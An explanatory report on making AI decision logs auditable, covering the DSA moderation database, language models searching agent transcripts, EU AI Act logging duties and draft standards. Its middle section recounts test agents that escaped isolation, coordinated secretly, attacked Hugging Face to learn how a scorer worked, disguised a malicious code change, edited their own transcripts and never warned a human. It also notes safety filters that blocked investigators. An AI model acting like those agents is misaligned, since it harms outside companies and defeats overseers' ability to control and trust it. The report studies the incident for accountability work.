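| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Facebook's totals in the database and in its own report differ by about 7%, which different counting methods might explain. YouTube's report lists about 176 times as many actions as the database does. Snapchat's report lists only 2,961 actions taken after the public reported illegal content, while the database lists 1,755,538.

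The timing of submissions was also uneven, although the law requires them "without undue delay". TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days, and its median delay between a decision and its statement was 17.6 days. X submitted almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period and had a median delay of 30.9 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually submitted their statements on the day of the decision, so prompt reporting is possible, at least for platforms with fewer decisions to report.

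These mismatches prove that at least one source is incomplete or uses different definitions, but they don't show which one. A perfect match would not have proved both correct either, because the platform writes both. The housing auditor could rely on a payment system that another department ran, but here the public has no record written by anyone other than the platform. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) proposes extending the comparison to the platforms' internal data, which would help a regulator that can demand that data.

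### The missing content and Article 40

The database doesn't contain the posts, videos or products that platforms restricted. An outsider can learn that a platform removed a text for hate speech on a given day by fully automated means, but can't read the text to judge whether it was hateful. An accurate moderation system and one that removed harmless posts at random could produce identical statements. Outsiders can therefore use the database to measure how often, how fast and on what declared grounds platforms act, but not how often their decisions are correct.

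Publishing the content would often defeat the purpose of removing it, and would expose the people who posted it. The Commission instead points researchers to Article 40 of the DSA. This article requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to give access to their data for research on systemic risks (European Commission, 2025). Researchers apply through a national authority, which vets them. In principle, a team could draw a random sample of statements, send the platform the identifiers it had assigned to them, and ask to see the underlying posts. If two trained readers agreed that 120 of 1,000 removed posts broke no rule, the team could estimate the error rate at 12%, which it could not do from the public database alone.

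Access under Article 40 is much narrower than access to the database. Article 40 doesn't apply to most of the 367 platforms because they are too small. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a policy paper, stresses that the research must concern systemic risks, so a person who wants to contest one removed post would have to use the appeals process. Platforms also can't provide posts they have already erased.

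In their 2026 study, Trujillo and colleagues cite work describing substantial barriers to researchers' access. Platforms have to publish catalogues of the data that vetted researchers can request, but GESIS, a German social science institute, notes that platforms can edit these pages at any time without listing the changes. GESIS therefore saves every catalogue on a fixed schedule and compares the copies to detect removed datasets.

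### Searching inside an agent's transcript

A database query can search the fields of a moderation statement, but most of an agent's transcript is free text, and a single incident can produce more of it than a team could read. Suppose the housing agent read the payslip at step 12, calculated the new amount at step 15 and sent it to the payment system at step 18. An auditor looking for the cause of the wrong amount needs to find step 12, where the agent misread 200 euros as 700, because the later steps were correct given that reading.

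Language models are the obvious tool for this search, and two benchmarks from 2025 measured how well they do it. Who&When, by Zhang and colleagues, collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. The best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. TRAIL, from the evaluation company Patronus AI, contained 148 long transcripts with 841 labelled errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 11% on a measure that required both the location and the type of each error.

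Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are probably a poor guide to what current models can do. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, newer models usually named the software fault that a coding agent had been working on, but they often failed to notice altered records. Naming that fault is also a different task from finding the agent's own mistake.

An unreliable model does more damage when an auditor uses it to count cases than when it only suggests where to look. If the model points to the wrong step in a transcript, the auditor can open that step and see that nothing is wrong there. But suppose 30 of the 300 cuts in March involved a misread payslip, and the auditor uses a model to find them. The model correctly flags 24 of the 30 (80%) and wrongly flags 27 of the other 270 (10%), so the auditor counts 51 cases, more than half of them false alarms.

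The auditor can correct the total after measuring the model's error rates on a random sample of transcripts that people have read in full. If $q$ is the share of cuts the model flagged, $s$ the share of real errors it catches and $f$ the share of sound cuts it wrongly flags, then the true share of errors, $p$, is approximately

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Here $q$ is 51 out of 300, or 0.17. Subtracting 0.10 gives 0.07, and dividing by 0.70 gives 0.10, or 30 cuts. The correction recovers the right number of errors but doesn't identify the affected households, and it fails if the model's error rates differ between groups. If the model misses more errors on handwritten payslips, for example, households with those payslips will seem to have suffered fewer mistakes.

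For this error, the auditor might not need a language model. Entry 4417 cites payslip 88 and records 700 euros of overtime. If the agency keeps its payslips in a structured format, a simple program could compare the recorded amount with the cited payslip for every cut in March and list the mismatches.

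## What happened when independent investigators worked from a company's AI logs?

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers used language models to search about 1,300 transcripts from agents that OpenAI had been testing. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The researchers wanted to find out what the agents had done during a break-in at another company, and why.

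The break-in began while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

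### Two companies with part of the record each

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, work out a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face could tell from the log that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used.

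Hugging Face published a longer technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. The agents had taken over someone else's rented computing environment and used it as their base. While shutting them out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from that environment and matched them with records from its own platform. This gave it a log of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of them occurred on 11 July. The total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the agents may have taken more.

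OpenAI took four days after the disclosure to connect the attack with its own agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference. On 19 July, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. OpenAI linked this activity to ExploitGym but not yet to Hugging Face.

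The link between OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because it knew its attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

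Each company had records that the other lacked, and they could join them because the same credentials, server address and account appeared in both sets. These details served the same purpose as the transaction numbers an auditor uses to match the housing agency's log with the payment system. But the companies made the match almost by accident, through a routine request to replace some credentials.

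OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. When the agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July, OpenAI investigated and found that someone had gained administrator access, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp the significance of the messages. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. More detailed logs probably wouldn't have helped, since staff had already found the message board and the test it came from.

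### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them free use of its models for the analysis. They estimate that this usage would have cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

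Before they started, the two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were any of them in ordinary use?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did this change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question, which proved useful. ExploitGym's developers hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The investigators concluded that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and so found the package server and each other.

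Under the agreement, the investigators also couldn't examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first message boards, which agents had set up during training in May, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

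OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them describe the omission. They stated that it hadn't, except where the report notes otherwise. This safeguard is sensible, but readers still can't check some of the results. For example, the investigators first calculated that the transcripts had lost 7.5% of the agents' activity on one kind of fault, then lowered the figure to between 3 and 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for thinking the first figure was too high.

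### Testing for missing transcripts

The investigators had about 80 transcripts at the start of their first visit. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200, along with a copy of the message board that contained 1.2 million relevant entries. Many of these entries were fragments of files. Once the fragments were reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators needed to know what the search had missed. During their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of these in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about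 300 messages about the attack and could trace only a quarter. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, Wijk and colleagues estimated that their transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

By then, the investigators had submitted two versions of their report to OpenAI, both based on these transcripts. In the second, they warned that they could be missing important events. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected with a simple search for the message board's address. This brought the total to about 1,300.

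The investigators then repeated their test on the larger set and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. (The report's breakdown adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.) They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one message in a sample of 100 untraced, the true gap could be nearly 5%, but that would still be a clear improvement on 30%.

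Here the message board acted as a second record that could expose omissions in the transcripts. It was a weaker check than the housing agency's payment system, because OpenAI supplied both records. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would also be missing from both. The investigators found that agents had communicated elsewhere too, though probably much less. Agents could also have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, because by 19 July they had administrator access to the systems that ran it. The investigators saw no successful attempt to do this and thought one unlikely.

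A stronger test would be to look in OpenAI's transcripts for each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, because OpenAI didn't assemble that list.

### What the transcripts could establish

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 11:00 at step 160, they would place step 130 at 10:30. This works well if the steps take similar amounts of time. If step 101 alone took 40 minutes, the estimate for step 130 would be about 20 minutes too early.

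The investigators checked their method of reconstructing times against 20 exact times from OpenAI and against known times they had set aside. They found it accurate in most cases, and they labelled the times in their charts as reconstructed. These times are accurate enough to show that the attack grew rapidly on 11 July, but may not be precise enough to show which of two agents made a discovery first. The investigators say inaccurate timestamps may explain one puzzling sequence of events.

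Most transcripts also had small gaps. When an agent's computing environment was reset, the transcript lost its recent activity, but any messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. One agent found its own messages there and had no memory of sending them. Other transcripts ended while the agent was still active. In one case, a message appeared on the board two hours after its author's transcript ended.

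At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down, but they don't know why. A log of who or what started and stopped each run would probably have answered this, but they didn't have one for those hours. Without it, a reader could conclude that the agents gave up or that OpenAI stopped them, and the transcripts don't establish either.

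Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The investigators found only small alterations, but they couldn't rule out having missed others.

### Reading with an unreliable assistant

Three people couldn't read this much text in six days, so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Like Hugging Face, they ran into safety filters at first, until OpenAI gave them a version without the cyberattack filters. OpenAI also raised the amount of text they could process per minute tenfold. The investigators searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, then checked some of the results by hand.

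The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from three of the twelve searches. They caught several errors in the rest. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. None of the agents went on to warn anybody.

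The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One of the attacking agents had submitted a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the attacking agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

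GPT-5.6 Sol also had a sort of conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have.

I therefore trust the report's positive findings more than its negative ones, because a person can check a positive finding by opening the transcript. The finding that no agent warned a human depends on the search having missed no warning in 1,300 incomplete transcripts.

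### Why the agents attacked

The transcripts were most valuable for explaining motive. Hugging Face could see many of the agents' actions and inferred that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to their test. The investigators, who had the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, concluded that many of the agents already knew how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had.

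A chain of thought can misstate what drove a decision, but this account has better support than most. Hundreds of agents planned their work in messages to one another, and it is hard to see how they could have coordinated around a motive that none of them wrote down. The investigators still couldn't test the account by rerunning the agents under different conditions. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident, so that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Deactivating and encrypting the model was understandable after it had attacked another company, but doing so removed the best way of finding out whether the agents would have attacked without encouragement from others, or with a task they could solve.

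Readers of the published report see less of the evidence than the investigators did. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, citing the need to protect its intellectual property. They paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases, along with some words they weren't sure they had understood. Outsiders have to trust these paraphrases, including some that describe how agents considered whether the attack was ethical.

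### Was the investigation independent?

The report itself gives grounds for criticizing the investigation. OpenAI set the dates, had to approve the questions, supplied both the data and the model used to read it, and could remove non-public information from the result. Three people with six days on site could hardly examine an incident involving more than a thousand agents. The excluded questions were the ones most likely to embarrass the company, such as why it let the tests continue after the warning in June and what its agents did inside its own systems after 13 July.

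The investigators also acknowledge an informal pressure. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Wijk and colleagues say this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but add that "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions".

In their defence, the investigators point out that their access widened during the work. OpenAI invited them back twice, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them question nine of its researchers in some depth, and helped to show that the earlier transcripts were incomplete. After the second visit, the investigators were willing to publish with the limitations stated, which would have given a company that wanted to hide the worst of the incident an easy opportunity to do so.

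Both sides have a point. There is good evidence that the investigators could find unwelcome facts within the agreed scope. They reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had knowingly joined an attack outside their task and that none of these agents had alerted a human. But the investigators had little control over the scope, and even an honest investigation can leave out what the public most needs to know.

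For the rest, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own report. The company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but OpenAI engaged those advisers itself. The METR and Redwood team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The two reports don't always match. Both describe an agent that found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them to the board, but the investigators mention two working credentials and OpenAI mentions 14. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that they counted different things, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

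### The access METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR set out what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. AI companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review the investigation of the most serious ones. In May, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted this way, based partly on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

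The investigators received only part of the access on METR's list.

| Access METR asked for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with small gaps, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
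| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retrain models without parts of the training data, to see what caused the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

The last two rows concern the cause of the behaviour, which transcripts of the incident can't establish. OpenAI said that some of the agents had been trained while an earlier message board was in use, and one of its researchers told the investigators that agents had also been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Either could help explain why so many of them joined in. To find out, someone would have to search the training records for earlier examples of the behaviour and test a model trained without them.

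METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first so that the public gets the basic facts quickly. The August report fits the description of the narrower investigation fairly well. A second, broader investigation would need OpenAI's agreement again, unless an authority had the legal power to demand the records.

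## What do laws and standards require to be logged, kept and disclosed?

The EU's AI Act will soon require AI systems that it classes as "high-risk" to log their own activity, and it will let authorities demand the logs. An agent that reduces public housing support probably counts as high-risk. These duties don't apply yet, so they don't cover the cut of 3 March 2026.

The EU planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but an amendment of 8 July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the text with the new dates, the logging duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits, hiring and credit scoring. It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys. Softer transitional rules apply to systems already in use by those dates.

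### What a high-risk system has to record

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the log must capture events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in operation. The provider is the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the one that uses it. If the housing agency bought its agent from a software company, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

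Article 12 lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a police watchlist. Its log must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The log must identify these people because Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An auditor could use these fields to review every match, but not to work out how often the system missed someone on the watchlist, because the minimum fields leave out faces that produced no match.

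Article 12 has no such list for the housing agent. It doesn't mention the old amount, the new amount or the approval, though the provider would struggle to argue that the line `update_support household=20931 OK` helps anyone spot a wrongful cut. It also doesn't specify who writes the log, so the provider's own software could write all of it, including the record of a caseworker approving the cut.

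Zhao and colleagues argue that logging under Article 12 isn't enough for an audit, because the article doesn't identify the records that would settle a particular claim. The housing agency could comply and still be unable to support its claim that a caseworker approves every reduction. The most useful evidence for that claim is in the approval register and the payment system. If these are separate from the AI system, the duty to keep the AI system's automatic logs probably doesn't cover them.

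### Six months for the log, ten years for the manual

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

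Six months is short for a dispute about public benefits. If these rules had applied in March, the agency could have argued that it was free to delete entry 4417 on 3 September. A court that took up the household's case in November might then find no record of what the agent did, although it would still have the technical documentation describing how the agent should work, which Article 18 obliges the provider to keep for ten years. The household could reply that six months is only a minimum, and that a period "appropriate" for benefits must at least cover the time people have to appeal. That seems the better reading, but it isn't explicit in the Act.

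Both articles also cover only logs under the organisation's control. A software company that hosts the agent may hold the entire log. An agency that never arranged to receive a copy would then have nothing to keep and might not be in breach. The agency can prevent this by requiring access to the logs in the purchase contract.

A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, is more specific than the law about the content of records. It lists attributes that records often contain, including a unique identifier, the user or system that logged the event, and the context in which the record arose. It also advises protecting records against unauthorised changes and deleting them securely when the retention period ends. The guide isn't binding, so an auditor can cite it as evidence of good practice but not as a legal duty.

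### Who can demand the logs

Under Article 21, a provider must give an authority that makes a reasoned request access to the logs the provider controls. Under Article 26, deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with the authorities. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police products on sale, access to documentation and training data. They can see a system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

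Article 73 of the Act also protects some evidence after a serious incident, which can include a breach of fundamental rights. The provider must investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would help with the problem the investigators at OpenAI faced when they couldn't rerun the main model.

None of these provisions gives the household or the newspaper a right to the log. The household can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, and the authority can request the log, but the Act doesn't entitle the household to read it. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. The newspaper can learn from the Act's public register of high-risk systems that the agency uses one, but the register doesn't contain the system's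 decisions.

Outsiders therefore have to rely on other laws. Under EU data protection law, the household can ask for a copy of its own personal data, which should include most of entry 4417, and it may have a separate right to an explanation. The newspaper can try a freedom of information request, because the housing agency is a public body. Freedom of information laws differ between countries, have exceptions for privacy and business secrets, and rarely apply to private companies. The DSA's public database of moderation decisions is unusual in letting anyone see individual records.

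### Two logging standards, neither finished

Companies usually rely on technical standards to turn general duties like those in Article 12 into a design. Two such standards are in preparation. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical basis for logging, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links each requirement to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

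Under a rule called presumption of conformity, a provider that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. A regulator who disagreed would have to show why. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that designs its own logging has to show that the logging meets the requirements.

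Neither standard seems to have been published yet. ISO/IEC 24970 entered the formal approval stage for final drafts on 28 August 2026, and the *Artificial intelligence* page of DIN, the German standards body, still lists the German edition as a project, even though the title includes the year 2026. CEN, the European committee for standardisation, opened prEN 18229-1 for national comments on 28 May 2026 and forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. If CEN keeps to that date, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply the standard before the duties begin.

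CEN's national members and authorised distributors sell the drafts. Only the opening pages are free, so people affected by an AI system would have to pay to read the full rules for its log. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in access to certain European standards, including ones on toy safety, because they form part of EU law (case C-588/21 P). This ruling should help anyone who requests access to prEN 18229-1 once the Official Journal cites it.

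The free pages of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, define an "event" to include an expected change that doesn't occur. If the housing agent should wait for a caseworker's approval and none arrives, the missing approval is an event, and a log could record it directly instead of leaving an auditor to notice a gap. The pages define "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, so a log that omitted a cut would lack integrity even if every hash check passed.

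The same draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let "a competent authority or provider" verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This requirement works well for detecting an undisclosed change of prompt or model. It is less useful to a household, which isn't among the intended readers and may want to challenge a rule that the agent applied exactly as designed.

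The draft also says that if the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the provider must arrange for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Six months could be far too short if a wrongful cut caused a household to fall behind on its rent and lose its home. Repayment wouldn't undo that loss, but the agency might regard the cut as reversible because it could repay the missing 140 euros a month.

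ISO/IEC 24970 focuses more on engineering. The free part of CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the standard, covers several of the problems with clocks. A timestamp must be as accurate and precise as the type of event requires, and the documentation must justify that choice. Entries should follow the order of events where this is technically feasible. The documentation must also explain how the provider chose which events to log and what the system does if it runs out of space for them. An auditor could learn from this, for example, whether a full disk stops the housing agent or only its log.

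The choice of events to log depends on risk, so two providers that assess risk differently can produce different logs for the same task. The 2025 draft allows outside observers to contribute entries, so the payment system, for example, could also write to the log. The draft suggests that an entry include a timestamp, source, event type, content and severity level. It leaves the provider to decide whether the content includes the support before and after a cut.

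VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, summarizes the later clauses. The information to log is mostly error details, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. This would help an engineer whose system had crashed, but the cut of 3 March ran without a technical error, so most of those fields would be empty even though the amount was wrong.

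According to VDE's summary of the access rules, a third party may see the logs only if it has permission and can guarantee that it will store them securely, keep them confidential and delete them when it no longer needs them. These conditions are reasonable for sharing a household's payslip, but when an operator has to grant permission still depends on a law or a contract.

### Rules and drafts outside the EU

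Australia's technical standard for AI in government comes closer than Article 12 to describing a system change log. Under *Statement 4*, agencies "must" provide end-to-end auditability. The possible measures listed include recording the system version and who modified the system, under what authority and why. With that information, an auditor could link the housing cut to the new income rule and the person who approved it.

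However, the list begins with "may include", so an Australian agency could claim to be auditable based on its documents and independent reviews without keeping this record. The standard also mentions configuring whether the log captures inputs and outputs, which means an agency could switch them off. It encourages agencies to publish audit results for public accountability, but doesn't extend this to the logs behind them.

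The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a draft called AIMS on the identity and permissions of AI agents. According to Zhao and colleagues, the September 2026 version requires audit records to be tamper-evident and include at least seven fields. These fields include the action the agent requested but not the values that determine its effect, so a housing agency could meet the minimum by recording "reduce support" without recording by how much. AIMS is better on approvals, because a click in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorisation unless it leads to a grant from a separate server.

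In an IETF draft, the word "must" marks a requirement that software has to meet to conform. It creates no legal duty, and this draft may still change. An agency could bind a supplier to the draft by writing a particular version into a contract, and could add the missing values there too.

NIST's draft AI 300-1, published in July 2026, contains templates for publicly documenting datasets and models but leaves whole AI systems to future work. Zhao and colleagues point out that it therefore has no defined field for an approval step or for the policy that controls what an agent may do. A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, published that August, covers the evaluation of AI systems. Outsiders could learn something from both kinds of document about how a model should perform, but they would need a decision log to find out what it did in a particular household's case.

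US state laws on powerful AI models have so far focused on companies' safety procedures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to publish a log of decisions, and it exempts the incident reports from public records requests. Its redaction rules are useful beyond California. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

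| Instrument | Force | What it asks of logs | Access it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic recording, kept for at least six months | Authorities, on request |
| prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 | Voluntary and still in draft | Events chosen according to risk | None by right, with conditions for third parties |
| Australian technical standard | Instruction to government agencies | Auditability, with details left to the agency | Auditors |
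| AIMS | Draft for software developers | Seven fields and protection against alteration | None by right |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Draft guidance | No decision log | Public documentation of models and data |
| California's 2025 Act | Binding on developers of the most powerful models | No decision log | Published safety documents, with redactions |

The older American rules on audit trails for drug companies are stricter than anything in the table, but even they give the right of access to the regulator, not to patients.

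### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Removing names from a log may not make it anonymous. Suppose the housing agency published the date and both amounts for every cut. A landlord who knew that a tenant's support had fallen from 620 to 480 euros in early March could probably find the entry, and would then learn about the overtime too. If the agency rounded the amounts to the nearest hundred and gave only the month, the entry would show a fall from 600 to 500 euros. The landlord would find it harder to pick out, but a newspaper adding up the losses would record 100 euros instead of 140.

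Logs contain personal data about staff as well. In a Finnish case decided in 2023 (C-579/21), a bank customer who had also worked for the bank wanted to know which of his colleagues had looked at his file. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked at it. He wasn't entitled to their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights, and then only if the employees' own rights were taken into account. A log may therefore have to include names that some of its readers aren't allowed to see. For example, a biometric system's log must identify the people who verify a match, but that doesn't make their names public.

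Trade secrets are a stronger reason for withholding some log fields than others. The software company might have a case for withholding the wording of its prompt, but it would have a much weaker one for withholding income rule 7, because households have to be able to find out how the agency calculates their support. If the log had separate fields, the company would have to defend the secrecy of each one, so a blanket refusal like the one in the Australian rental subsidy case would be harder to justify.

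Disclosure can also help people evade controls. Suppose the agent refers a household for a fraud check when two payslips differ by more than 30%. If the agency published the threshold, a dishonest applicant could keep the difference at 29%. Passwords should never be in the log, and details of a software vulnerability should stay out of public copies until someone has fixed it. The agency should set a date for reviewing that redaction, which may otherwise become permanent.

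### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

The agency can keep one full log and give each reader a different view of it.

| Reader | View of the housing log |
|---|---|
| Household | Its own entry, with the reason in plain language |
| General public | Monthly totals and a file of entries with sensitive fields removed |
| Newspaper or researcher | Searches of a fuller log on the agency's premises |
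| Appointed auditor | All entries, payslips and transcripts needed for the audit |
| Regulator | Whatever it can lawfully request |

Statistical offices have long offered the third kind of access. A researcher works on a computer, and staff check everything before it leaves that computer, releasing only tables that don't identify anyone. The newspaper could count the single parents who lost support without taking away a list of them. Staff might withhold the number for a village where only one household was affected, because a neighbour could work out which household it was.

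The agency could cheat in two ways under this arrangement. It could load an incomplete log onto the computer, or it could block an embarrassing table on the pretext of privacy. The appointed auditor can guard against an incomplete log by comparing the number of entries and the root with a checkpoint from March. Somebody outside the agency, such as a national statistics office, should check the tables to prevent the agency from blocking them on a pretext.

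For the public file, the agency might replace household numbers with keyed hashes, which mix in a secret held by the agency. The same household gets the same hash each time, so readers can link a cut with a later correction. Without the secret, outsiders can't recover the household numbers by trying all 100,000 five-digit possibilities, which they could do quickly with an ordinary hash.

Hashing can also show that a redacted entry is otherwise unchanged. The agency would hash each of the entry's 13 fields separately, with a different random number for each, and then compute the entry's hash from those 13 hashes:

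1. The agency gives the newspaper the fields that it is willing to disclose, with their random numbers.
2. For the household number and the pay details, it gives only the hashes.
3. The newspaper hashes the disclosed fields, adds the hashes of the hidden ones, and computes the hash of the whole entry.
4. It uses an inclusion proof to check that this hash belongs to the log as it stood at the March checkpoint.

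The agency could hide the overtime this way but couldn't change 480 euros to 580 without the newspaper noticing. With 16-byte random numbers, the method would need about 200 extra bytes per entry. The agency has to adopt it when it first writes the entries, because a checkpoint made from ordinary hashes of whole entries won't support it later.

The method can't show whether the agency had a good reason to hide a field. To make that checkable, each gap needs a label, such as "household income, withheld for privacy", and an independent reviewer needs access to the full text to check the label against it. The investigators at OpenAI had part of this protection because they had the right to state whether the company had removed anything important. A housing auditor with the same right could publicly contradict an agency that labelled an embarrassing approval "personal data".

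## How is a log tested for fitness for audit?

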